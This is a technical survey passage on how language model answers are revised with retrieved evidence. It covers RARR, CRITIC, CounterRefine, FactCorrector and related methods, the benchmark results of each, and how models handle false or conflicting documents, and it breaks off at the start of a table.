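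Many search programs rank pages by the words they share with the query. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Models via Plug-and-Play Retrieval Feedback*, point out that a text that supports an answer may share few words with the question, so it is hard to find by searching with the question alone. Adding a draft answer to the query can help even if the draft is wrong. If a model dates *Frankenstein* to 1831, a search for "Frankenstein 1831" should lead to pages about the revised edition, which are likely to mention the first edition of 1818.

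Huang and Deng (2026), in *CounterRefine*, describe a system that was asked who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. It searched the web with the question, read up to five excerpts and answered "Collin Roesler". It then searched for the question again, for the question followed by "Collin Roesler", and for the name alone. The new results included a list of recipients, which gave Annick Bricaud for 2018, and the model corrected its answer.

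Huang and Deng credit the searches that included the name, but their only test couldn't confirm this. On 300 HotpotQA questions, a version that just repeated the original question scored exactly the same as the full system. This was almost inevitable, because each question in this version of HotpotQA comes with ten paragraphs and the first search could already return all ten. They didn't run the comparison on the open web, where a second search can find new pages.

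### Research and revision in RARR

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built an early system that could check and edit a passage from any language model. One of their examples is a passage about the nasal cycle, which claims that a sleeping person's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. RARR works in five steps:

1. Google's PaLM model reads the passage and writes questions about each of its claims, such as how often the nostrils switch. It does this three times, and the system combines the questions.
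2. The system searches Google for each question, takes five pages and divides them into excerpts of four sentences. Another model ranks the excerpts by relevance, and the system keeps the best one for each question.
3. PaLM works out how the passage and the excerpt would each answer the question. Here the answers are 45 minutes and about two hours, so they disagree. If they agreed, the system would leave the passage alone.
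4. PaLM identifies the words that conflict with the excerpt and rewrites the passage, changing as little else as possible. The system rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or half of the text.
5. The system chooses up to five excerpts that together cover the questions as well as possible, and presents them as evidence for the revised passage.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat for each excerpt, using the latest version of the passage. In the example, the revision replaces 45 minutes with two hours. The excerpt gives an average and doesn't mention sleep, so it still doesn't fully support the new sentence.

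### Attribution and preservation

Gao and colleagues score a revision on two measures. One is attribution, the share of the revision's sentences that the evidence fully supports. For each sentence s, a human judge decides whether a reader would accept the statement "According to the evidence, s". A sentence can pass this test and still be false, because the source may be wrong.

For quick tests during development, a model replaces the human judge. For each sentence, it estimates the probability that each excerpt implies the sentence and takes the highest. The score is the average of these highest probabilities over all sentences.

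Preservation measures how much of the draft x survives in the revision y:

preservation = I × max(1 − Lev(x, y)/length(x), 0)

Here I is 1 if human judges decide that the revision fully keeps the draft's intent, and 0 otherwise. Lev(x, y) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn x into y. For example, "Frankenstein was first published in 1831." has 41 characters. Changing 1831 to 1818 takes two substitutions, so preservation is 1 − 2/41, or about 0.95.

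Neither measure is enough alone, because an editor could reach 100% attribution by replacing the draft with text copied from a web page, or 100% preservation by leaving the draft unchanged. Gao and colleagues therefore take the harmonic mean of attribution (A) and preservation (P), 2AP/(A + P), which is low if either one is low.

The RARR paper compared RARR with EFEC, an older editor trained on Wikipedia passages, using the same evidence for both. Each row of the table covers 150 passages.

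| Passages | Attribution of drafts | Attribution, RARR | Attribution, EFEC | Preservation, RARR | Preservation, EFEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's answers to factual questions | 35.4% | 43.4% | 48.3% | 83.1% | 10.4% |
| PaLM's reasoning on yes/no questions | 24.5% | 31.5% | 51.7% | 84.6% | 3.8% |
| Replies by LaMDA, a dialogue model | 13.2% | 28.3% | 48.7% | 78.1% | 23.7% |

EFEC often reduced a whole passage to one sentence, which is easier to support but loses most of the content. RARR kept most of the text, but more than half of the sentences still lacked full support. When the researchers edited 30 of the factual passages by hand, they reached full attribution with 88% preservation, so RARR missed many possible corrections. These results come from 2022 models, but newer systems still use the same workflow.

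The agreement check in step 3 prevents some unnecessary edits. In one case, the draft stated that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef, and the search found a general remark that ships' ballast water spreads marine species. Without the check, the editor changed the cause to ballast water, although the source didn't mention this starfish.

### What should the system search for?

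Gao and colleagues found that searching with the whole passage worked poorly because the results seldom addressed the doubtful claims. Searching with each sentence separately came close to RARR's usual scores, but it could return pages that repeated the draft's mistake. When a draft named California as the top peach producer, this search found an article with the same claim. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. CounterRefine runs the same risk when it searches with the draft answer, though it also searches again with the original question.

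Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* that RARR's questions can miss claims or be about things the draft never mentioned. For a passage about the danger posed by the volcano Mount Rainier, one question was about its height. Their system, FIDES, instead splits the draft into single facts and searches for those. It also replaces pronouns with names, because a search for "It is considered dangerous" finds nothing useful.

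With GPT-3.5 on one set of factual questions, the evidence supported 68.1% of the content after editing with FIDES and 55.6% after editing with RARR. But FIDES had reached 66.5% before editing, so nearly all of its lead came from finding more supporting text. A search for a statement tends to find pages that agree with it, whether or not it is true, so this score can't show that FIDES corrects more mistakes.

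The choice of search program matters too. *Mask-to-Correct+* (Santra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) hides the suspect words in a claim and has a model fill the gaps using evidence from several search programs. It then selects the correction that the largest number of programs lead to.

### Repeated critique and direct evidence

RARR compares a draft with one excerpt at a time. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model searches for evidence while it writes a critique of its own answer. It considers whether the answer is plausible and whether it is true, writes search queries, and receives up to 400 characters from the top page for each query. It then writes a new answer based on the critique. The process repeats for up to three rounds and stops early if the answer stays the same in two successive corrections.

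Gou and colleagues tested how much the search contributed by removing it and keeping the instructions unchanged, so the model had to write the "search results" itself. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched an accepted one, with 500 questions per test. Text-davinci-003 is an older OpenAI model.

| Model and test | Draft | Revised with search | Revised without search |
|---|---|---|---|
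| ChatGPT, AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 62.0% | 55.2% |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 72.9% | 75.1% | 73.5% |
| ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 32.7% | 40.3% | 33.1% |
| Text-davinci-003, AmbigNQ | 44.2% | 50.0% | 42.0% |
| Text-davinci-003, TriviaQA | 67.4% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| Text-davinci-003, HotpotQA | 33.7% | 38.7% | 34.9% |

The average gain was 6.0 points with the search and about half a point without it. The drafts used no documents, so the test doesn't show whether it is better to search before or after drafting.

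Gou and colleagues also ran a version that used the correct answers to identify wrong drafts and revised only those. ChatGPT scored 69.6% on AmbigNQ with this version, compared with 62.0% with the ordinary one. Most of the difference probably comes from correct drafts that the ordinary version made wrong, even with a search engine.

ReFeed, a method by Yu and colleagues, uses the question and the draft answer together as a query to retrieve ten passages from a collection such as Wikipedia. It then gives the model the passages and the draft without a critique, so the model has to find any conflict between them itself.

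ReFeed has two optional additions. The first samples several drafts, searches with each one, and pools the results, so that a single bad draft doesn't determine what the model reads. The second chooses between the answers from before and after retrieval. It calculates the average log-probability per token of each answer:

(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens, input)

Here t is the number of tokens in the answer and xᵢ is the token at position i. The input for the draft is only the question, while the input for the revision also includes the draft and the passages. The system keeps the answer with the higher average. The comparison probably favours the revision, because a model tends to give a high probability to words it can copy from its input, even when those words are wrong.

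Yu and colleagues report that ReFeed improved results by over 6.0% when the model had no worked examples in its instructions and by 2.5% when it had a few. The baselines used no retrieval feedback.

### A gate that keeps most drafts

CounterRefine is more cautious about changing an answer. After the second round of searches, the model must reply with a decision to keep or revise the draft, a short answer, and one piece of evidence. The instructions allow a revision only if the evidence strongly supports a different or more exact answer. A program then rejects the revision if any of these conditions holds:

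- It is empty, doesn't answer the question or repeats the draft.
- The question calls for yes or no, and the revision is anything else.
- The question asks for a name or a thing, and the revision is a clause, a long phrase or a description.
- The question asks for a date or number, and the revision contains none.
- The model has cited no evidence.
- The revision has too little wording in common with the evidence. A date, for instance, must share at least one year, month or other number with it.

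If the program rejects the revision or can't read the reply, the draft stands.

Huang and Deng tested CounterRefine on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The baseline used the same model and search tool but stopped after the first answer. CounterRefine raised the share of correct answers from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5.

With Claude, the method changed only 5.6% of the answers. Of these changes, 180 turned a wrong answer into a correct one and 8 did the opposite, so it repaired about 11.5% of the wrong drafts and spoiled 0.3% of the correct ones. At these rates, it would spoil as many answers as it repaired only if about 97.5% of drafts were already correct. Changing so few answers also left nearly nine in ten of the wrong ones uncorrected, although in many of those cases the searches may not have found the right information.

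The rules can't detect evidence that answers a slightly different question. For example, when the model was asked who had appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg as Chief Justice of India, its draft correctly named the president, Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed. The second search found a text about the government behind the appointment, and the model changed the answer to the prime minister, Indira Gandhi. The program accepted the new answer because it was a name and appeared in the evidence.

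Huang and Deng measured the effect of the rules only on the 300 HotpotQA questions. Removing the rules lowered Claude's score by 1.3 points (four questions) and raised GPT-5's by 0.3 (one question). The low rate of harm may therefore be due more to the careful instructions than to the rules.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

SimpleQA answers are only a few words long, but a paragraph can contain a dozen claims, some true and some false. A retrieved passage that supports one claim may contradict another. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to record which passages support or contradict each claim.

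A model first splits the answer into individual claims and replaces pronouns with names. The system searches Google for each claim. A model then labels the relation between each claim and each retrieved passage as support, contradiction or neither, with a probability. It also labels the relations between passages, since the passages may contradict each other.

The system combines these labels into a probability that each claim is true. Every claim starts at 0.5, and a passage from a reliable source starts with a 0.99 probability of being true. The system counts a claim as true if its probability ends above 0.5, false if it ends below 0.5, and unverified if it stays at exactly 0.5. The editing model receives the false claims with all the passages linked to them, and a list of the unverified claims to remove. RARR, by contrast, usually left claims in place when it found no evidence for them.

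The cycle repeats until the answer's factual precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports, reaches a set level or stops rising. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the method on 200 answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Half of the answers in the full dataset came from people and half from a model told to include errors. The last column shows the results when a model rewrote the answers without documents.

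| Model | Precision before | After FactCorrector | After rewriting without documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Granite 4.0 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

FactCorrector improved precision by 0.21 on average, but for three of the four models, rewriting without documents did about as well. The questions cover common topics that the models probably knew from training. On biographies, where the facts are more obscure, FactCorrector's lead over rewriting without documents was much larger. The scores may overstate the improvement, because the same program measured precision and identified which claims the editor should change.

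Precision also doesn't account for true claims lost in revision. In a human check of 30 answers, FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the incorrect claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones. The answers contained an average of 2.3 incorrect and 4.4 correct claims, so an average revision fixed about 1.5 errors and lost about 1.2 correct claims, though the omissions may matter less to a reader than the errors did.

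### Correcting the reasoning before the answer

Fixing one claim can leave others inconsistent with it. In one of RARR's tests, the draft stated that Homer Simpson had five fingers and so needed only one hand to count to five. RARR correctly changed the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion.

*CheckRLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by correcting a reasoning model while it is still working. After each paragraph of reasoning, a second model lists the factual claims that matter for the question. The system searches for each claim and for the original question, and retrieves three documents per search. The second model then corrects any errors in the paragraph with as few changes as possible, and the reasoning model continues from the corrected text.

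One question was when the director of the film *Slap Her... She's French* was born. The reasoning model guessed that the film was from the 1980s and that David Zucker had directed it. The first check changed these to 2002 and Melanie Mayron. In the next paragraph, the model gave Mayron's date of birth as 21 July 1968. The second check searched for this claim and corrected the date to 20 October 1952.

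Checking only at the end failed on the same question. The model had already named a different wrong director, Jim Abrahams, and given his birth date. The check corrected the name to Mayron, but its searches had been about Abrahams, so it found no birth date for Mayron, and the model answered 1965. Correcting the first step early had given the system the right name to search for next.

The table compares checking during reasoning with checking afterwards. QwQ-32B did the reasoning and Llama 3.3 70B did the checking. The scores are F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer. Questions in the first three tests require several facts, while those in SimpleQA usually require one.

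| Test | No documents | Checked after reasoning | Checked during reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.4 | 58.8 | 66.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 34.6 | 60.2 | 73.4 |
| MuSiQue | 18.5 | 31.5 | 39.6 |
| SimpleQA | 10.5 | 38.3 | 40.0 |

Checking during reasoning helped much more on the first three tests than on SimpleQA. This fits the explanation that checking stops early errors from affecting later steps.

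The size of the checking model also matters. Across all the tests, CheckRLM averaged 45.4, compared with 41.5 for Search-o1, a method in which the reasoning model decides when to search. With smaller checkers of 8 to 32 billion parameters, CheckRLM averaged 37.8 to 40.5. Training a 14-billion-parameter checker on examples of good and bad corrections raised CheckRLM's average with that checker to 42.6, slightly above Search-o1.

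### The cost in searches and model calls

CounterRefine requires the least computation of the newer methods. It uses three or four searches and two model calls per question, including those for the draft, while its baseline uses one of each. RARR requires more computation as it generates more questions. If a passage leads to five questions and two disagreements, RARR uses five searches and ten calls to PaLM: three to write questions, five to check agreement and two to edit.

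FactCorrector requires far more model calls because it compares every claim with every passage. An answer with 10 claims and 30 retrieved passages requires about 300 calls for these comparisons alone. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also trained a 5-billion-parameter model that corrects an answer in a single call, but it raised precision less.

CheckRLM makes up some of the time it spends on checking by correcting errors early, which keeps the model from reasoning further on false assumptions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it took 3.3 seconds per question, compared with 3.9 for Search-o1 and 1.8 for reasoning without documents.

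*FastDC* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the same steps more efficiently, in a workflow that first looks for unreliable answers and then corrects them as RARR does. To find them, the model writes ten more answers to the same question, and a program measures how far these differ from the draft and how confident the model was in the draft. The workflow corrects only drafts with high uncertainty.

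A minimal edit repeats most of the draft, so generating it again one token at a time wastes computation. FastDC proposes stretches of existing text, and the editing model checks several tokens at once. Suppose the draft says that a museum first opened in 1997 and is in central Rome, but the evidence gives 1998. After the model writes "The museum first opened", FastDC proposes the draft's next words. The model accepts "in", replaces 1997 with 1998, and can then accept the rest of the sentence from the draft. In tests with Qwen2.5-14B, 38.3% of the model's output matched text from the draft for long answers, and 26.8% did for short ones.

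FastDC also starts the next agreement check before the previous one has finished. If the previous check leads to an edit, FastDC discards the next check's result and repeats that check on the edited text.

| Measure | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers completed per second | +54.7% | +21.6% |
| Average time to complete an answer | −34.4% | −18.4% |
| Processor time | −36.2% | −25.7% |

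These savings came mainly from changes other than reusing text. For long answers, adding text reuse alone lowered the number of answers per second by 16.1%, because checking several tokens at once slowed down other requests on the same processor. Handling the two kinds of work separately more than reversed the loss. For short answers, the largest gain came from sharing computation among the sampled answers while their wording was identical.

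The faster system, FastDC, produced the same text as the ordinary system for every question they both answered, under settings that remove random variation from the way a processor groups requests. Correction still takes time, and more than half of long answers needed it. On a single processor handling up to 32 questions at once, a long answer took 38 seconds on average with FastDC, compared with 47 with the ordinary system.

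## When does revision with retrieved documents help, and when does it make a correct answer wrong?

RARR and ReFeed search only after drafting, so the model revises with documents it didn't have when it wrote the draft. Kamoi and colleagues object that comparing the draft with the revision can't show that revision itself is useful, because the documents alone might explain the improvement. Testing this requires a third answer that the model writes from the same documents without a draft, as in standard retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

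The same confusion can arise without retrieval, when a strong model revises a weaker model's drafts. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, checked for it by also having the strong model answer without a draft. GPT-4o mini answered 33.3% of the GPQA science questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 87.4% when Gemini Flash revised GPT-4o mini's drafts, but Gemini Flash scored 89.9% without them. The gain came from using a better model, and the drafts contributed nothing measurable. Drafts did help when a strong model wrote them and a weak one revised them.

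### Repairs and harms on 25,870 questions

*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) compared all three answers on short factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B first answered each question from memory. A search program then found five Wikipedia passages, and the same model revised its draft after reading them. Its instructions were to keep the draft unless the passages clearly supported a different answer. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded the answers against lists of accepted ones.

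The researchers used three search methods. DPR compares numerical representations of what texts mean, BM25 matches shared words, and the third method uses a model to rerank BM25's results by relevance.

| Search method | Drafts correct | Repaired, share of all drafts | Harmed, share of all drafts | Revisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 47.38% | 9.32% | 3.05% | 53.65% |
| BM25 | 47.38% | 10.58% | 3.33% | 54.63% |
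| BM25 with reranking | 47.38% | 13.42% | 3.06% | 57.75% |

Repairs and harms are both shares of all drafts, so accuracy after revision is the initial accuracy plus repairs minus harms. For DPR, this is 47.38 + 9.32 − 3.05 = 53.65.

Revision with DPR corrected 17.7% of the wrong drafts (9.32/52.62) and made 6.4% of the correct ones wrong (3.05/47.38). At those rates, revision would stop improving accuracy once about 73% of drafts were correct. But the rates depend on the questions. On TriviaQA, 78% of the drafts were correct and revision still raised accuracy by 4.5 points, because it corrected a third of the wrong drafts and made fewer than 4% of the correct ones wrong.

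One of the drafts that revision made wrong had correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife. The top retrieved passage, which described the film *The Private Life of Henry VIII*, confirmed this answer by mentioning the execution of "his second wife, Anne Boleyn". The passage then described his later marriages, and the model took a different name from it, changing the answer to Anne of Cleves.

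In other cases the passages were about something else. The model had correctly answered that the Golden State Warriors won their first championship in 1947, but the search returned articles about the team's seasons from 2015 to 2018, and the model changed its answer to 2015. When the question was about the screenwriter of *The Terminal*, the search returned passages about *The Terminator*, and the model replaced Sacha Gervasi with William Wisher Jr.

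Most of the risk comes from such mismatches. With DPR, revision made 16.5% of correct drafts wrong when none of the five passages contained an accepted answer, and 2.7% when at least three did. Reranking helped the model fix more wrong drafts but did not reduce the number of correct drafts it made wrong. When none of the reranked passages contained the answer, revision made 21.1% of correct drafts wrong, perhaps because reranking favours passages that look relevant even when they answer a different question.

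### Predicting whether a revision will help

With DPR, always revising gives 53.65% accuracy, and revision makes a correct draft wrong on another 3.05% of questions. A perfect method for choosing between the draft and the revision would keep the draft in those cases and reach 53.65 + 3.05 = 56.70%. It would gain nothing else, because always revising already includes every answer that revision corrects.

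Whether to revise a draft should depend on the retrieved passages as well as on how likely the draft is to be wrong. A wrong draft is worth revising only if the passages can correct it. If they are about another subject, the model will at best replace one wrong answer with another. A correct draft may be safe to revise if the passages clearly support it.

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether revision would repair a draft answer, harm it or make no change. For training, they generated a draft and a revised answer to each of about 135,000 questions and labelled each pair with one of these three outcomes. The model makes its prediction from the question, the draft and the passages, before a revision is generated. The system revises when the predicted probability of repair exceeds that of harm by more than a threshold, which the researchers set on separate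 questions.

With DPR, this policy reached 54.91%, which is 1.26 points higher than always revising. This closed 41% of the gap between always revising and choosing perfectly, compared with 40% and 36% for the other two search methods. The policy allowed 94% to 96% of the repairs, but also 38% to 46% of the harms. With DPR, the harms it prevented added about 1.63 points, and the repairs it missed subtracted 0.37.

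For comparison, the researchers trained the same model to predict only whether the draft was correct. Using this prediction to decide when to revise gained 0.58 to 1.11 points over always revising, and predicting the outcome of the revision added another 0.23 to 0.68. The added gain was statistically clear across repeated training runs only for DPR. Judging the draft therefore provides much of the gain, provided that a trained model judges it. When Llama was asked whether its own draft was true, the policy based on its answers revised at least 85% of the drafts and gained less than 0.1 points.

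The prediction depended mostly on the retrieved passages. When the researchers retrained the policy with passages retrieved for other questions, its gain over always revising fell from 1.10–1.33 points to 0.18–0.25 points.

### Revision compared with standard RAG

The next table adds the standard RAG answers and a second model, OLMo 3 7B, whose drafts were correct 29.17% of the time. In the last two columns, a trained policy chose between the draft and one alternative.

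| Model and search method | Always revise | Always standard RAG | Choose draft or revision | Choose draft or standard RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPR | 53.65% | 49.12% | 55.03% | 57.08% |
| Llama, BM25 | 54.63% | 50.51% | 56.39% | 58.33% |
| Llama, reranked | 57.75% | 55.85% | 59.04% | 61.14% |
| OLMo, DPR | 40.64% | 41.57% | 43.54% | 47.52% |
| OLMo, BM25 | 41.77% | 42.65% | 43.94% | 48.09% |
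| OLMo, reranked | 47.39% | 49.59% | 48.82% | 53.41% |

A system that has to treat every question the same way should use revision with Llama and standard RAG with OLMo. The objection holds for OLMo, because the documents could have given it at least as large a gain without a draft. For Llama, revision added between 1.9 and 4.5 points beyond what the documents gave without a draft.

When a policy can choose between the draft and another answer, standard RAG is a better alternative than revision for both models, by about two points for Llama and four to four and a half for OLMo. This holds for Llama even though its standard RAG answers were less accurate than its revisions, because a revision often repeats the draft and so tends to fail on the same questions. A fresh answer fails on different ones, which makes it more useful when the draft is wrong. With DPR, the trained policy choosing between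 the draft and standard RAG reaches 57.08%, slightly above the 56.70% that a perfect choice between draft and revision would reach.

Adding the revision as a third option produced no significant gain. With Llama, the revision was the only correct answer on 181 to 323 of the 25,870 questions, and the policy rarely identified those cases.

The instructions probably account for some of this. The revision prompt favoured the draft, while the standard RAG prompt told the model to treat the passages as authoritative when they clearly answered the question. A more neutral revision prompt, which made Llama more likely to change the draft, lowered the accuracy of its revisions by 0.3 to 0.9 points but raised the score from always choosing the better of draft and revision to 57.22% with DPR.

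### How far do these results carry over?

The experiment used models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Unlike the smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B harmed only 1.24% to 1.64% of all drafts, so the trained policy had little harm to prevent and gained less than 0.2 points. There may be even less to prevent with leading models. In the CounterRefine experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made only 0.3% of its correct drafts wrong. Those drafts already drew on a search, so CounterRefine's gains of 4 to 6 points are better evidence for revision than RARR's. But the reviser also had results from further searches, and those extra documents may explain the improvement. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues didn't generate standard RAG answers for GPT-OSS-20B, so the evidence that standard RAG beats revision comes only from the two smallest models.

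The exact rates are also uncertain. One person who didn't know which answers were drafts checked 480 pairs and agreed with the grading model on more than 90% of the answers. In this sample, revision repaired 8.5% of drafts and harmed 5.7%. The net gain of 2.8 points had a 95% interval from −0.6 to 6.1.

Revision may help more with long answers, because a reviser can correct one sentence and leave the rest, whereas a short answer is either kept or replaced. In *ArbGraph*, Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on questions that need several paragraphs to answer, and measured the share of reference facts in each answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, standard RAG included 64.6% of the facts and CRITIC, which revises a draft after checking it, included 73.3%. With Qwen3-4B, the figures were 63.5% and 76.3%. However, CRITIC uses more computation on each answer, and this score doesn't penalise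 false statements.

### False documents

The harms described so far came mostly from passages that were true but irrelevant, but passages can also be false. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how models respond to a false document when they can answer correctly without it. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news, each with a document that contained the answer, and then altered the answer in the document by varying amounts. Six models answered each question with and without the document. The answer without the document corresponds to the draft, although the model didn't see that answer when it read the document.

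GPT-4o followed a wrong document over its own correct answer in 60.8% of cases, and Claude Opus did so in 31.3%. Both models followed a correct document over their own wrong answer about 90% of the time. Claude Opus was therefore better at distinguishing the two situations, not just less likely to follow documents in general.

Models were less likely to follow a document when its error was implausible. For example, GPT-4o was asked when a congressman became chairman of a House committee, which was in 1976. Without a document, it answered 1975. It followed a document that gave 1965, but not ones that gave 1899 or 2053. Models were also less likely to follow a document when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer.

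Wu and colleagues used this to build a simple correction, which, like ReFeed's optional rule, keeps the answer with the higher average token probability. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Accuracy rose to 75.4% when they instead ranked each probability among those of other answers from the same source, memory or document, so that an answer from memory with an unusually high probability for its source could be chosen over a more typical answer from a document. That improvement suggests that raw probabilities do favour answers copied from a document. However, the correction also led GPT-4o to keep more of its own wrong answers when the document was right.

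Wu and colleagues deliberately filled the test with errors, so these percentages don't describe ordinary searches. The models are also old. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, with 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one true passage and one false passage in the style of a news report.

Lai and Huang also varied the instructions. In the plain version, they told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if the two conflicted. In the checking version, they told it to check that the passage was sufficient, relevant and consistent, and then to answer from the passage or decline. The table covers events from before the models' training data ended.

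| Model | False answer adopted, plain | False answer adopted, checking | Correct with true passage, plain | Correct with true passage, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

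The first column includes questions that the models couldn't answer alone, where following the passage is reasonable. For two models, we can use the published figures to calculate the rate on just the questions they could answer alone. With the plain instructions, DeepSeek-V3 adopted the false answer on about 63% of those questions and Llama 4 Maverick on about 70%, so neither was more resistant than GPT-4o had been in 2024.

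The checking instructions made every model worse. A well-written false passage is relevant and consistent, so it passes the check, and under the instructions the model must then answer from it. With true passages, the models often declined to answer. For example, when asked which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini answered correctly under the plain instructions whether the passage was true or false. Under the checking instructions, it gave the false name from the false passage and declined to answer when given the true one.

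Giving the passage priority seems to cause more of the problem than checking it does. On 902 questions about later events, all five models adopted about 97% of the false answers when told to put the passage first without checking it. Adding the check lowered that figure for every model. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the comparison isn't exact.

The most effective remedy was to warn the model that the passage might be misleading and tell it to put its own knowledge first. This restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking instructions had displaced, while accuracy with true passages stayed within a point of the plain version. But a warning can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers about the later events.

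### Weighing a document against the model's knowledge

An instruction to favour the passage or the model's memory is a fixed rule, and Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove that no fixed rule can be best for every collection of documents. They give a system 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If a share f of the documents is right, the average score is:

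S(f) = f × S(1) + (1 − f) × S(0)

Suppose a system that follows its documents has an average score of S(1) = 0.70 when they are right and S(0) = −0.60 when they are wrong. If a fraction f of the documents is right, its overall average is 1.30f − 0.60. A system that answers only from memory might score −0.01 whatever the documents contain, so following the documents is better only if more than about 45% of them are right. These numbers are close to what Pham Van and Tran measured for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on questions whose supporting facts they had altered.

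How strongly a document conflicts with the model's predictions doesn't show which one is wrong, so it isn't enough to decide case by case whether to rely on the document. AdaCAD, an existing method, gives the document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B and wrong documents, the average weight was 0.375 when the model had learned the right answer and 0.367 when it hadn't. On the questions whose answers it had learned, the model was wrong 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD and 19.9% of the time when it used the document normally.

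Pham Van and Tran's own system uses two further pieces of information. The first is a set of notes in which the model writes down what it knows about the question. The system collects notes in six separate runs, and facts that recur across the runs count as more reliable. The second is the share of documents that the user expects to be right, π. A small trained model estimates the probability P that each candidate answer is correct, and the system adjusts this estimate for answers that come from the document:

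logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

The logit of p is log(p/(1 − p)), and π₀ is the share of right documents in training, which was 25%. For example, if an answer from a document starts with a probability of 40% and the user expects 75% of documents to be right, the answer's odds rise ninefold, from 2:3 to 6:1, and its probability becomes 86%. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability is above 50% and otherwise declines to answer.

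On the paper's own test, scored out of 100, the system reached 45.3 with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. Results on other tests were mixed. On the questions of Wu and colleagues, where 89% of the documents contained an altered answer, the system beat ordinary reading by 11.1 points with Llama, but a method that ignored the documents and declined to answer 62% of the questions did better still. On yes/no questions about housing law, where Qwen's own knowledge was poor, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for ordinary reading. The system suits cases where the model knows the subject well and the documents are unreliable, but someone has to estimate how unreliable they are.

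### Documents that contradict each other

A search can also return documents that contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites an earlier finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous, and Pham Van and Tran cite a figure of 57% for web queries.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts from different sources about invented people, places and products, so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Most models favored government sources over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference, which is a serious weakness for systems that search the web, where many pages copy from one another. Fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping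 at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

ArbGraph, the method that Niu and colleagues propose, deals with repetition and contradiction before the model writes anything. It splits the documents into single claims, merges claims that state the same thing, and drops those unrelated to the question. A model then marks which of the remaining claims support or contradict each other. Each claim has a credibility between 0 and 1. In every round, the system picks up to three contradictions, preferring pairs in which both claims are credible and their scores are close:

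intensity = (pᵢ + pⱼ) / (1 + |pᵢ − pⱼ|)

A model compares the two claims in each pair, along with the claims that support them, and picks a winner if the evidence is sufficient. The system then adds 0.8 to the logit of the winner's credibility and subtracts the same amount from the loser's. Claims that end with a credibility of at least 0.3 go to the model that writes the answer. A claim that started at 0.5 would fall to 0.31 after one loss and 0.17 after two, so it would have to lose twice before the system discarded it.

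Niu and colleagues report that ArbGraph's long answers included 84.9% of the reference facts with Llama 3.1 8B and 83.3% with Qwen3-4B, which is 7 to 12 percentage points more than CRITIC and about 20 more than standard RAG. All the documents came from Wikipedia, which probably contradicts itself less often than the open web, so some of the gain may come from removing irrelevant claims rather than resolving contradictions.

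## Why is good feedback scarce, and what can replace it?

A search can show that a date is wrong, but not that a business plan is unsound or a story is dull. Kamoi and colleagues concluded from experiments up to 2024 that models can usually fix their answers once they have reliable feedback, and that the bottleneck is producing it. Reliable feedback is scarce because many tasks have no single correct answer, judging difficult work takes an expert, and critiques go out of date as models stop making the mistakes they describe.

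### Tasks without an answer key

A few tasks are easy to check even without a stored answer. Kamoi and colleagues cite a puzzle that asks for a way to make 24 from four given numbers, where a program only has to do the arithmetic to check an answer. A list of politicians born in New York is also fairly easy to check because a model can take one name at a time, but most tasks can't be divided this way.

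| Task | What a program can check | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
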